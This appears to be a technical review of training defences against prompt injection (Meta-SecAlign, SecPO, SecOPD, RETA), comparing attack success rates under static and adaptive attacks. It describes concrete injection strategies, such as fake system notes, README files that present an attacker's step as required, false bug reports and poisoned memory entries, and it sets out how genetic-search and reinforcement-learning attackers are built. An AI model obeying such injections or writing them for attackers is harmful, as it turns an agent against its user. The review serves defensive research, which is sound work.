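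### Static and adaptive results

SEP contains 9,160 test cases, each with its own injected instruction and a "witness word" that should appear in the response only if the model obeyed the instruction. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) ran static and adaptive attacks on models trained with the Meta-SecAlign recipe. A case counts as a successful attack if any permitted attempt works.

| Model and benchmark | Attack | Attempts per case | ASR, undefended | ASR, Meta-SecAlign |
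|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SEP | Fixed templates | 6 | 98.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SEP | Genetic search | 800 | 100% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SEP | TAP | 800 | 100% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SEP | PISmith | 10 | 98.7% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, AgentDojo | Fixed template | 1 | 26.9% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, AgentDojo | Genetic search | 800 | 81.3% | 78.8% |

In the genetic search, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising injections. PISmith trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning. The adaptive AgentDojo test used only 80 cases, and the attack succeeded in 65 of them (81.3%) without the training and 63 (78.8%) with it.

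The number of attempts alone is unlikely to explain the gap between a static ASR near 2% and an adaptive one near 79%. In principle it could, because if a model obeyed just 0.2% of injections, independently of one another, an attacker with 800 tries would succeed about 80% of the time. But PISmith's attacker, after practising on 100 question-answering examples, reached a 95.1% success rate on 1,024 SEP cases with only ten tries each and no further learning. If those tries were independent, about a quarter of its injections must have worked, so it had evidently found a way of writing injections that works on tasks it had never seen.

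The *Meta-SecAlign* paper's own results on static attacks are similar. It gives the same 2.2% on AgentDojo for Qwen3.6-27B, but 6.4% on SEP, where SecPO reports 2.9%. The difference on SEP probably comes from scoring. Meta-SecAlign counts any response containing the witness word as a successful attack, while SecPO also requires nine out of nine verdicts from language-model judges to confirm it.

In the paper's one adaptive test, GCG succeeded in 20.7% of cases on the 8-billion-parameter model and 47.1% on the 70-billion-parameter one, down from 87.0% and 98.1% without the defence. GCG had access to the weights and could score up to 256,000 candidates per case, yet it did far worse than searches limited to 800, though the comparison is loose because the benchmarks differ. GCG leaves the injected command unchanged and appends 20 nonsense tokens, while the other attacks rewrite the command and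 the story around it. Changing the injection strategy seems to have helped the attacker more than a much larger search did.

The team that built Meta-SecAlign also built its predecessor, SecPO, and a weak result for SecPO makes the new method look better. But other researchers had already found a similar result.

### "The Attacker Moves Second"

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had reported an ASR near zero, but the new attacks achieved an ASR above 90% against most of the 12. Chawin Sitawarin, a co-author of StruQ, worked on the search attack.

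Nasr and colleagues argue that no new kind of attack was necessary. Their methods all repeat the same loop of proposing injections, scoring how well they work on the defended system, and using the best to write the next batch. They ran the loop with gradients, with reinforcement learning, with a genetic search led by a language model, and with more than 500 people in an online competition. For each defence, they chose the attack that seemed most likely to work. On a subset of scenarios where they compared the genetic search with the human entrants, the search succeeded in 69% and the entrants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

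The defences included prompts, filters, hidden-signal checks and three trained models. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against StruQ in every case tested. A typical successful injection was written to look like a system message, claiming that the output software expected a validation token on the first line and giving the attacker's word as that token. The genetic search raised the attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo from the reported 2% to 96%. The third model, Circuit Breakers, is a defence against jailbreaks, and it failed every time.

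The 96% is higher than SecPO's 78.8%, though both used the same attack settings. The base models differ because SecPO's, Qwen3.6-27B, did not exist in 2025. On that model, the search reached only 81.3% even with no defence. In both cases, training did little to stop the attack.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a smaller gap on a 4-billion-parameter model. Averaged over several kinds of defence, the worst ASR rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. ASR reached at most 50% against the defences that had looked strongest, including Meta-SecAlign. The rise is partly an artefact of case selection, because the static tests covered 420 cases and the adaptive tests covered 40 that He and colleagues had picked as vulnerable.

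Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no limit on compute, so their results show that an attack exists but not how much it costs to find. The cost has since fallen. SecPO reports that a reimplementation with cheaper models can make 800 attempts on each of the 80 AgentDojo cases for under $200 in total. The attacker needs to see how the target responds, which is an obstacle when the target is someone else's private agent.

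### Why a low static ASR can mislead

A model could have an ASR of 2% on fixed templates because it has learned never to follow instructions in the input role, or because it has learned to recognize the training injections, which are blunt, unrelated requests at one end of the data. No test built from the same templates can distinguish between these explanations.

SecAlign's trouble with the last instruction shows that training can produce the superficial rule. Meta-SecAlign varies the position of the injections, which removes that cue but leaves others. It still draws the injected task at random, so the task is almost never related to the user's request, and it still words the task as a plain question or command. He et al. argue that such models learn to reject text resembling the training injections without checking whether an action follows from the user's request. One injection their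 search found contains no command. It reads like the agent's own notes, reporting that Alice is the most active member of a channel and presenting a link to the attacker's site as the natural way to thank her.

Fixed attacks can expose the same weakness. DTaP, a benchmark of realistic agent tasks, includes strong prewritten injections, and Chen and colleagues ran 1,838 of them on Qwen3.6-27B. Meta-SecAlign training lowered ASR only from 50.8% to 45.9%. In the 481 cases where the injection was close in subject to the user's task, such as an instruction to give a plausible but wrong diagnosis when the user wants a diagnosis, ASR fell from 58.8% to 55.1%. Nobody had adapted these attacks to the defence, so the training transfers poorly to unfamiliar strategies, which an adaptive attacker searches for deliberately.

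Meta-SecAlign's resistance transferred across wording, position and type of task. The model trained on short single-turn tasks, but its resistance carried over to agents calling tools. It also resisted "ignore previous instructions" phrasings absent from training. When another language model worked between two and ten paraphrases of one command into the middle of news articles, ASR on the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 52.9% to zero. On AgentDyn, another benchmark of fixed attacks on agents, ASR for Qwen3.6-27B fell from 22.0% to 4.8%. The resistance transferred poorly, however, to injections that make the attacker's action look like part of the user's job.

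Nasr and colleagues point to image recognition, where training on precomputed or weak attacks also failed against adaptive ones. Only training on attacks optimised inside the training loop produced lasting robustness, and only to the kinds of attack that the loop searched over.

### The case for cheap training

*Meta-SecAlign* states that strong adaptive attacks still work, and defends its method mainly on the grounds that it takes little compute. Training the 8-billion-parameter model takes half an hour on eight H100 processors, and training the 70-billion-parameter model takes seven hours on eight H200s, or 56 GPU-hours. The trained model needs no extra compute to run. It also loses little utility. Across eight benchmarks, the 70-billion-parameter model's largest loss was 2.7 percentage points, which is equivalent to one task on a web-browsing test of 37.

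In return, the operator gets protection from people who paste in a known attack. SecAlign recommends the method to anyone whose goal is to stop attacks that involve no optimisation. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. They say only that the trained models offer no meaningful security against adaptive attackers, which is compatible with SecAlign's recommendation.

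The DTaP result is awkward for defenders because attackers need no skill to copy an effective injection strategy once someone has published it. Fixed-example training needs so few resources that there is little reason to skip it, but it may protect less as better injections circulate.

Meta-SecAlign's usefulness for agents with memory also depends on the software knowing which text to trust and assigning roles accordingly. An email clearly belongs in the input role, but it is harder to choose a role for a retrieved memory that the user wants invoices copied to a certain address. If the software puts the memory in the input role, a model trained to ignore instructions there may ignore genuine preferences too. If the software puts it in the user role, where CrAIBench put its false memories, the training does not teach the model to distrust it.

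The training also does not clearly protect the write stage. When asked to rewrite commands without carrying them out, the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model. That skill helps when a model reads a hostile email, but it could also lead a model summarising the email into memory to record the false invoice preference accurately.

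## SecPO: training on attacks searched for during training

Meta-SecAlign prepares all its injections before training starts, and an attacker who keeps rewriting an injection usually gets past the trained model. Chen and colleagues, from the Berkeley group behind Meta-SecAlign, published SecPO in October 2026. It searches for new injections against the current version of the model throughout training, and it also changes the loss. With both changes, an attacker allowed 800 attempts per case succeeded in 8.8% of AgentDojo cases, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. All of these results concern prompt injection.

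According to Chen and colleagues, only companies that keep their training methods private had previously reported success with adversarial training against prompt injection. One earlier attempt, ARLAS, improved security on AgentDojo by only about 1%, even though the test attacks were weak and static.

### How the search works

SecPO starts from 19,157 examples built the same way as Meta-SecAlign's, each with an unrelated task to inject into the data. It then searches for a more persuasive way to present the injected task, without changing the task itself. The search uses a version of PAIR, a published jailbreak attack in which one language model writes attacks and another grades the results.

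For each example, eight searches run in parallel, each starting from a different template. The pool of templates includes claims of authority, urgency, role play and corrections to the user's task. The current checkpoint (the model as trained so far) answers all eight injected inputs. A judge model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) scores each answer from 1 to 10 for how far it carried out the injected task, and suggests an improvement. An attacker model (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) then uses the recent attempts, scores and suggestions to write eight new injections. After the first round, 29 rounds of refinement bring the total to $8 + 29 \times 8 = 240$ trials. The software trains on the injection with the highest score, even if a final check finds that it failed.

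In one published example, the intended task is to write a program that finds the prime numbers between 4 and 20, and the injected task is to make an anagram of "fire". The search produced a fake system note that presented the anagram as a required final validation step after writing the code. SecPO trains the model to prefer answering with only the program over making the anagram. The note is much more like the injections that beat StruQ in Nasr and colleagues' tests than the blunt requests in Meta-SecAlign's training set.

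SecPO updates the model's weights after every 256 examples, or about 75 times in its single pass over the data. Before each update, the search tests about 61,000 candidates, or 240 per example. SecPO uses the best of the 240 in place of the most damaging attack possible, which is the inner maximum in Mądry and colleagues' formula.

SecPO's training search is only a rough substitute for a determined attacker. When Chen and colleagues tracked the judge's scores, the search rarely found an effective injection after about the 30th update, so more than half of the training used attacks that mostly no longer worked. Other search methods still found attacks that worked on the finished model in about 12% of cases, which means the training search stopped finding them before a determined attacker would. Starting with a search that uses little compute and switching to a stronger one later might make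 better use of the same total compute, but nobody has reported trying this.

### Changing what the reference model reads

In Meta-SecAlign's DPO loss, the reference model (the frozen, undefended copy) reads the injected input and often obeys it, which holds the trained model close to the behaviour it is supposed to lose. SecPO gives the reference model the clean input instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecPO}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)}\right), \qquad \Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_{\text{inj}}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

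As before, $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the response to avoid. $\Delta_l$ is the same difference for $y_l$. Only the reference model's input has changed.

Chen and colleagues justify this by describing an ideal model. Given an injected input, it would respond as if the injection were absent. Given a clean input, it would respond exactly as the undefended model does. Together these conditions give

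$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

No such model exists, but its responses to the training inputs are available anyway. The software made each injected input from a clean one, so it can show the clean one to the undefended model. (This works only during training, because a deployed agent has no clean copy of a hostile email.)

Suppose, with invented numbers for the omelette example, that the undefended model gives the recipe a log-probability of −60 and the yoga answer −20 on the injected input. On the clean input, it gives the recipe −20 and the yoga answer −120. Training starts from the undefended model, so the initial DPO loss is 0.69, as before. Under SecPO, $\Delta_w$ is $-60 + 20 = -40$ and $\Delta_l$ is $-20 + 120 = 100$. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$ is −14 and the loss is about 14.

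Now suppose training lowers the yoga answer's log-probability by 20. The DPO loss falls to 0.13, and the example's effect on the weights drops to about a quarter of its earlier size. The SecPO loss is still about 12, and the example's effect remains close to its maximum. If the injection had never affected the undefended model, the two losses would have been identical. SecPO therefore concentrates training on the examples where the injection worked. It changes how strongly each example moves the weights, but not the direction.

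In a trial on Llama-3.1-8B without the attack search, DPO lowered the average log-probability of the insecure response to about −400, and SecPO to about −700.

### What the training costs

Running 240 trials on each of 19,157 examples requires 4,597,680 candidate injections. The attacker model must write all of them except the opening templates, the checkpoint must answer each one, and the judge must score it. If the attacker model writes each injection in one call, the run makes about 9 million calls to commercial models, plus about 170,000 final checks.

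The run on Llama-3.1-8B took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. Eight of the GPUs were used only to run the checkpoint for the search.

| Method | GPU-hours | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign, 8B model | 4 | |
| SecPO with live search, 8B model | 288 | Attacker and judge calls |
| Fastest gradient attacks, one pass over the data | about 319 | The training itself |
| SecPO with saved attacks, 27B model | 56 | The original search |

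Live search thus took about 72 times as much GPU time as Meta-SecAlign on the same model, though the processors differed slightly.

Chen and colleagues don't report what they paid for the commercial models. Their cheapest test attack allows a very rough estimate. It makes 64,000 attempts for at most $200, or about 0.3 cents each, and at that price 4.6 million attempts would cost about $14,000. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, because the test attack uses different models and longer tasks. The GPUs would cost $1,440 at an assumed $5 per GPU-hour, so the GPU-hours may leave out most of the expense.

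This also changes the comparison with gradient attacks such as GCG. Chen and colleagues say the fastest of these takes about one GPU-minute per example, or 319 GPU-hours for one pass. They call this computationally difficult, but their own run used about 54 GPU-seconds per example. The better reason to search with a language model is that its injections read like ordinary text, while gradient attacks tend to produce gibberish that a simple filter can catch. The search can also send many requests at once to commercial services, which shortens the wait even if it doesn't reduce the total work.

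A third way to generate attacks is to train an attacking model by reinforcement learning. The attacker would have to keep learning as the defended model changed, which Chen and colleagues consider almost infeasible outside the largest AI companies.

They tried the low-compute method that Xhonneux and colleagues had used against jailbreaks, which attacks the model's internal vectors instead of its text. Against fixed templates, all six versions had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than Meta-SecAlign, at 2.2% to 7.0% compared with 1.8%. One version also cut the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 46.7% to 25.9%. That loss of ability is a serious objection. The ASR comparison is less informative, because Meta-SecAlign's 1.8% on those templates is a poor guide to how it performs against adaptive attacks.

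Reusing the attacks saves the most GPU time. The search on the 8B model produced one optimised injection for every training example, and Chen and colleagues used these to train Qwen3.6-27B in seven hours on eight H200s. The preferred and rejected answers were Qwen's own earlier responses, so only the injections came from the smaller model's run. If GPU time grows in proportion to model size, a live search against the 27B model would have taken nearly 1,000 GPU-hours instead of 56. The group has published the saved attacks, so other developers can train on them without repeating the search.

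### Transfer to attacks absent from training

SecPO trained models on attacks found by PAIR. Chen and colleagues then tested it against three attack methods they had kept out of training. On the 8B model, with 1,024 cases from the SEP benchmark, the genetic search succeeded in 12.3% of cases and TAP in 12.2%, each with up to 800 attempts per case. PISmith succeeded in 7.0% with ten attempts. The 27B model, trained on the saved attacks, did about as well, with success rates of 13.3% for the genetic search, 12.5% for TAP and 1.8% for PISmith.

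These attacks partly resemble the ones used in training. In all four methods a language model writes the injections, and the test attackers can easily arrive at the claims of authority and false urgency that the training search started from. The results are good evidence that resistance carries over to other search methods and larger budgets, but weaker evidence that it carries over to injection strategies the training never covered.

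DTaP tests strategies more directly, because other researchers wrote its injections, which target agents in 12 domains. SecPO's training data contained no agent tasks, but ASR on the 27B model was still only 7.6%, while Meta-SecAlign barely improved on the undefended model. When one injection asked for a wrong diagnosis, the SecPO model returned the correct one, while the Meta-SecAlign model followed the injection.

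But SecPO, like Meta-SecAlign, is weaker against injections close in subject to the user's task. ASR was 12.3% in the 481 such cases and works out to about 6% in the rest.

On AgentDojo, none of the 949 static attacks succeeded. The genetic search succeeded in 7 of 80 cases, which gives the 8.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6% to 17.2%. (The benchmark was set to repeat the user's request to the agent, a mild defence in itself, for every model in the comparison.)

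The most surprising transfer was to images. In Repeat-After-Me, an attacker writes instructions on a picture and revises them up to 1,600 times. The attacks tried to extract private information or trigger harmful tool calls, and never succeeded against the 27B SecPO model. They succeeded 77% to 100% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, depending on the goal. None of the training attacks used images, so SecPO seems to have taught the model something more general than what text injections usually look like.

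Neither model achieved this by refusing to work. Average scores on six tests of instruction following, science and mathematics changed by less than one percentage point for either model. On AgentDyn, which requires the agent to change its plans based on what it reads, the 27B model completed 43 of 60 tasks, the same number as before training. In one of these tasks, the user wants their new shoes replaced if the rating is below 4.0. The model found a rating of 3.2 in the shop's data and bought a better pair within the budget.

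SecPO raised utility under attack on DTaP from 65.8% for the undefended model to 74.5%. This measure counts every case in which the agent finished the user's task, even if it also carried out the attacker's. The agent did both in 75 cases, and without them the SecPO figure would be about 70.4%.

### Separating the attacks from the loss

SecPO changes both the training attacks and the loss, so Chen and colleagues also trained models on the searched attacks with the old DPO loss. The table gives attack success rates on SEP. The corresponding rates were all above 84% with the Meta-SecAlign recipe, which uses fixed attacks and the DPO loss.

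| Model and training attacks | Test attack | Attempts per case | DPO loss | SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, live search | Genetic search | 800 | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 8B, live search | TAP | 800 | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| 8B, live search | PISmith | 10 | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| 27B, saved attacks | Genetic search | 800 | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| 27B, saved attacks | TAP | 800 | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| 27B, saved attacks | PISmith | 10 | 6.5% | 1.8% |

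On the 8B model, better attacks account for most of the improvement. On the 27B model, training on the saved attacks alone cut PISmith's success rate from 94.0% to 6.5%. It helped much less against the other two methods, and the genetic search still succeeded in 60.9% of cases. A likely reason for the weaker results is that the attacks were found against a different model, and some may not work on Qwen at all. The SecPO loss may get much better results from the same attacks because it gives more weight to examples where the injection influenced the undefended model. But the two models also differ in size and training settings. Nobody ran a live search against the 27B model, so it isn't clear how much of the 60.9% comes from reusing old attacks.

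The table leaves out the SecPO loss with Meta-SecAlign's fixed attacks, which Chen and colleagues didn't test against these three methods. They did test it against GCG on the 8B model, where ASR was 15.4% with the SecPO loss alone, 8.7% with the searched attacks alone and 5.8% with both.

A related recipe helps fill the gap. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, trained Qwen3.6-27B on fixed attacks but, like SecPO, had the undefended model read the clean input. The model in training answers the injected input, and the undefended model then scores that answer token by token:

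$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z_t \mid x_{\text{clean}}, z_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x_{\text{inj}}, z_{<t})$$

$z_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $z_{<t}$ is everything the model has written before it. Training makes a token more likely when $A_t$ is positive and less likely when $A_t$ is negative. This scores each token separately, whereas DPO can only prefer or reject a whole response. If the model writes an omelette recipe and then adds a paragraph about yoga, the recipe can score well while the yoga paragraph scores badly.

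Peng and colleagues reported that PISmith succeeded in 9.0% of cases against their model and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign, which they presented as an order-of-magnitude improvement in security. But when Chen and colleagues ran the genetic search on the same model, it succeeded in 86.7% of cases. Training on the saved attacks instead of the fixed ones, with nothing else changed, lowered that to 34.4%. It also lowered PISmith's success rate to 0.4% and the attack success rate on DTaP from 48.4% to 15.5%.

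The clean reference was evidently not enough without strong training attacks, at least in this recipe. The experiment also shows that a single adaptive test can be misleading. PISmith's attacker learns from its own successes, so a model that blocks nearly all its early attempts may leave it with little to learn from, even though a different attacker can still get through. For the same reason, the 1.8% in the table is probably a less reliable guide to SecPO's security than the 13.3%.

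### What the attacker pays

Training can also make attacks more expensive. On AgentDojo, a successful genetic search took an average of 26 attempts and cost $0.88 against the undefended model, compared with 109 attempts and $5.92 against the 27B Meta-SecAlign model and 227 attempts and $34.90 against SecPO.

The SecPO average is based on only seven successes, and the median was much lower, at $13.20. The released model's Hugging Face page, *Qwen3.6-27B-Instruct-SecPO*, gives different results for the same test, with an ASR of 5.0% (four successes), an average cost of $43.40 and a median of $40.20. A few cases can evidently change these figures a lot.

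Both averages leave out failed searches, which an attacker also has to pay for. If an attempt costs the same in a failed search as in a successful one, a failed search of 800 attempts against SecPO costs about $123. Including the 73 failures raises the average cost of each of the seven successes to about $1,300. The same calculation gives about $18 for Meta-SecAlign. By this measure, SecPO made a success roughly 75 times as expensive, rather than the six times suggested by the averages.

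But the dollar amounts depend heavily on the attacker's choice of model. These searches used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is expensive. The cheaper version costs under $200 for all 80 cases. If it found the same seven successes, each would cost less than $29, including the cost of the failures. Chen and colleagues don't say whether it would find as many.

Chen and colleagues propose that the most capable models should refuse to write injections, so that defenders have better attack generators than attackers. In their tests, recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models already refused, but Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models still helped.

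An attacker may also be able to afford more when the target has a memory, because one stored preference can misdirect many invoices.

### The attacks that still work

Chen and colleagues examined the seven successful attacks on AgentDojo and the 140 on DTaP, and found that many presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one, the user asked the agent to repair a Python environment. According to a README file in the project, the tests would pass only if the agent also created and ran a small program that used MD5, an outdated and insecure hash function. The agent repaired the environment and then created and ran the program.

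In 75 of the 140 DTaP cases, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not notice the attack. The training search may have been slightly biased against finding such attacks, because an answer that abandons the user's task for the attacker's can earn a 10 on the judge's scale, while an answer that does both fits the description for a score of 8. The injected tasks were also picked at random, so they could be unrelated to the user's task. For example, a fake system note can claim that a prime-number program needs an anagram of "fire", even though the two have nothing to do with each other.

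Some attacks need no instruction. Chen and colleagues give the example of a false bug report that leads an agent to install the attacker's package as the fix. The false invoice preference works the same way if the agent's memory stores it as a plain statement about the user. A SecPO model is supposed to act on facts in untrusted text, as it did with the shoe rating, but its training doesn't teach it to tell false facts from true ones.

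Like Meta-SecAlign, SecPO depends on the application to label untrusted text, and memory software may lose those labels. According to the Hugging Face page, if retrieved content is meant to have authority over the agent, the application needs a separate mechanism for that. A saved preference about where to send invoices is an example of such content.

SecPO's definition of a good response could also affect what an agent writes to memory. The preferred answer comes from an input without the injection, so the model learns to behave as though the injected text weren't there. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *SecFid*, point out that a model can avoid obeying an injection by either processing it as data or suppressing it, and that ordinary security tests count both as success. They found a trade-off between security and faithful processing across 48 configurations of models and defences.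 An agent that suppressed the hostile sentence while summarising an email would keep the poison out of its memory, but the same habit might make it omit a genuine instruction that the user had asked it to record. Chen and colleagues say that their training data targets only the ability to disregard injected text, and that different data might teach a model to process it faithfully.

The 27B SecPO model was trained and tested with its reasoning mode off. The closest comparison with reasoning on is the SecOPD model trained on the saved attacks. Its 15.5% on DTaP is about twice SecPO's 7.6%, but the two models were trained with different losses as well as having different reasoning settings.

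None of the experiments used an agent that keeps memory between sessions. The results apply most directly to the act stage, and only where the software puts a retrieved record in the role for untrusted text. Extending the search to the other stages would take more computation, because each of the 240 trials would need one session to plant the record and another to see whether the agent acts on it.

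## RETA: what happens when the training attacks are too alike

SecPO starts each search from several templates, which may help explain why its training transferred well to other search methods. A developer can also generate training attacks by reinforcement learning, rewarding an attacker model whenever one of its injections works. He et al. tried this and found that the attacker kept writing much the same injection, so the defender learned to resist that injection but stayed vulnerable to others. They built RETA to keep the training attacks varied. All the experiments in this section concern prompt injection, and none uses a memory that lasts between sessions.

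### How a successful attacker becomes repetitive

He and colleagues generated their first training attacks with RL-Hammer, a published method for training an attacker model. For each task, the attacker writes a group of $K$ injections, and the target agent runs once with each. An injection earns a reward of 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's task and still finishes the user's, and 0 otherwise. The method then compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

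$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}$$

Training makes an injection more likely if its advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In an invented example, the attacker writes eight injections and only one works, a note posing as an important message. That note gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so the attacker starts writing more such notes. Later, seven of the eight injections are notes that work, and the eighth is a new idea that fails. Each note now gets an advantage of only about 0.4, while the new idea gets about −2.6. Most new ideas fail at first, so training discourages them before the attacker can improve them. Once all eight injections work, they are rewarded equally, and the rewards no longer push the attacker to change.

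Jaques (2025) says in *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* that training an attacker on its own also tends to produce repetitive attacks when the goal is to extract harmful answers.

### The pilot on Qwen3-4B

He et al. ran RL-Hammer against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They turned the successful attacks into demonstrations of safe behaviour and fine-tuned the model on these and fixed-template attacks. The generated attacks clustered around two of AgentDojo's stock templates, ImportantMsgs and ToolKnow.

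| Measure | Attempts per case | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, average of five unseen static families | 1 | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| ASR, unseen InjecAgent family alone | 1 | 25.7% | 30.7% |
| ASR, genetic search on 40 cases | up to 200 | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| Utility under attack, unseen static families | 1 | 44.5% | 40.8% |
| Benign utility | no attack | 61.9% | 49.5% |

Here, utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent finished the user's task, whether or not it also carried out the attacker's.

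The rise on InjecAgent is 21 more successes in 420 cases, which could be partly chance, but the training clearly didn't help against that family. Across the other four families, average ASR fell from about 35% to 17%, so transfer was uneven. The average probably overstates transfer, because ImportantMsgs and ToolKnow are two of the five "unseen" families. He and colleagues had kept them out of the prepared attacks, but the attacker model produced similar attacks on its own.

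Some of the transfer was real. In separate runs with RL-Hammer, defenders had an ASR of 20% to 25% on ChatInject, an attack that imitates the markup of a chat transcript, compared with 46.2% for the undefended model.

The loss of benign utility is harder to justify. The trained model completed 12 fewer of the 97 ordinary tasks, but the genetic search still succeeded in 16 of its 40 cases.

### Rewarding unfamiliar strategies

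RETA first fine-tunes the attacker on six weak fixed attacks so it can write a basic injection. The attacker then practises on a frozen, undefended copy of the target model, and every injection that works goes into the defender's training set. Unlike SecPO, RETA never searches for attacks against a partly trained defender.

To measure variety, He and colleagues have a small language model read each injection and write a strategy record, with a name and a short explanation of how the injection makes the attacker's task look like something the agent should do. One strategy is to pretend that the current task is finished and reset the agent's instructions. Another is to disguise the attacker's task as an item on a to-do list. They compare these explanations instead of the injections because two injections can use different strategies even when most of their wording is the same, or the same strategy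 with hardly any words in common.

An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector $x_i$. RETA then learns a dictionary of 32 vectors, called primitives, that can be combined to approximate all the explanations collected so far:

$$\min_{V,\,a} \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lVert x_i - V a_i \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i \lVert a_i \rVert_1$$

The columns of $V$ are the primitives, and $a_i$ gives how much of each is needed to rebuild $x_i$. The first term penalises a poor approximation, and the second penalises large values in $a_i$, which pushes most of them to zero, so each explanation uses only a few primitives. A language model then describes each primitive based on the records most closely tied to it.

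When the attacker writes a new injection, RETA picks the five primitives that contribute most to rebuilding its strategy. A judge model reads their descriptions and gives a score $s$ from 1 to 5 for how fully they explain the injection. The attacker's reward for diversity is

$$r_{\text{div}} = 1 - \frac{s-1}{4}$$

An injection earns 0 if the dictionary completely explains its strategy and 1 if the dictionary can't explain it at all. The attacker also earns a separate, more heavily weighted reward when the injection succeeds. In the invented example, the new idea that failed would now get some credit, while another copy of the important-message note would get little beyond the reward for success.

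Every 50 training steps, RETA adds the strategies of successful injections that scored 1 or 2 to its records and relearns the dictionary. A strategy that was new in one period therefore no longer gets the bonus in the next.

### Checking each action against the user's task

RETA also trains the defender to write out its reasoning before each tool call. The reasoning should point out any attempt in the latest tool output to redirect the agent, and show that the planned call follows from the user's task alone. The user's request gives the model something stable to check against because an attacker can't change it, however they reword an email.

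For RETA, He and colleagues first fine-tune the defender on about 2,000 examples of such reasoning. They then train it by reinforcement learning on the collected attacks. The reward is 1 for not completing the attacker's task, another 1 for completing the user's task, and up to 0.5 for the reasoning.

To test the reasoning separately, they added it to the pilot's fine-tuning. ASR on the unseen static families fell from 19.6% to 4.2%, and the genetic search's success rate fell from 40.0% to 27.5%. Benign utility recovered from 49.5% to 54.6%. The training attacks were apparently no more varied than before, so their lack of variety can't be the only reason the pilot transferred badly. A model that learns a useful check can learn more from a narrow set of attacks than a model trained only on the right action.

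If applied to memory, the check could reject true preferences along with false ones, because the user's request alone doesn't call for copying an invoice to a saved second address. He et al. found a similar problem without memory, in which the model sometimes refused to use information in a tool's output even though the user's task depended on it. They also found the opposite failure, in which the model correctly described an instruction as untrusted and then carried it out.

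They didn't test memory or later sessions, and they name both as gaps in their evaluation.

### What the added variety achieved

To test the diversity reward, He and colleagues ran the attacker with and without it and divided each run into 50-step phases. They trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase and tested it on ChatInject, which the attacker's training had not included.

| Attacker's reward | ASR on ChatInject, first phase | ASR on ChatInject, last phase |
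|---|---|---|
| Success only | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Success and diversity | 50.0% | 20.0% |

The trends support the paper's argument. Without the diversity reward, later attacks were less useful for training, and a fixed dictionary of known strategies accounted for them more and more completely. Adding the reward reversed the dictionary trend, and the defenders improved.

The size of the benefit is much less clear. The runs ended only five percentage points apart, and the best result with the reward equalled the first result without it. The first defender in the rewarded run was no better than an undefended model, which accounts for most of the fall from 50% to 20%. He and colleagues don't explain why that defender did so badly.

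Their ablation of the full method doesn't settle the matter. Defenders trained by reinforcement learning on fixed attacks had an ASR of 26.0% on unseen static attacks and 50.0% under genetic search. Training on RETA's generated attacks lowered these to 4.2% and 17.5%, and the complete method reached 2.9% and 7.5%. This comparison shows that generated attacks were much better than fixed ones. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from their variety, because He and colleagues didn't include a defender trained in the same way on RL-Hammer's repetitive attacks. (The middle result also matches the pilot's reasoning variant exactly on static ASR and utility under attack, while differing on the other measures. That could be a coincidence or a copying error.)

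### The final averages and the 40 test cases

Averaged over six adaptive attacks, ASR on Qwen3-4B was 2.92% against RETA and 12.5% against Meta-SecAlign. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 3.75% and 5.0%. Each attack was tested on 40 cases per model, so each average covers 240 searches. On Qwen, 7 searches succeeded against RETA and 30 against Meta-SecAlign. On Llama, the counts were 9 and 12, a difference too small to mean much.

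The strongest of the six attacks, a genetic search with up to 200 attempts per case, is a better guide than the average. It succeeded against RETA on Qwen in 3 of 40 cases, or 7.5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 20%. Its success rate against Meta-SecAlign was 25.0%.

The adaptive attacks also seem rather weak. He and colleagues chose the 40 cases because at least one of six simple fixed attacks already worked on each, yet the adaptive attacks succeeded in only 32.1% of searches against the undefended Qwen model and 14.2% against the undefended Llama model. Small models wrote most of the injections, and the attacks trained by reinforcement learning had budgets of 80 to 260 queries. In SecPO's tests, attackers with 800 attempts succeeded every time against an undefended Llama model of the same size, though on simpler tasks. RETA's 2.92% therefore doesn't show that it would do better than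 SecPO against the same attacker.

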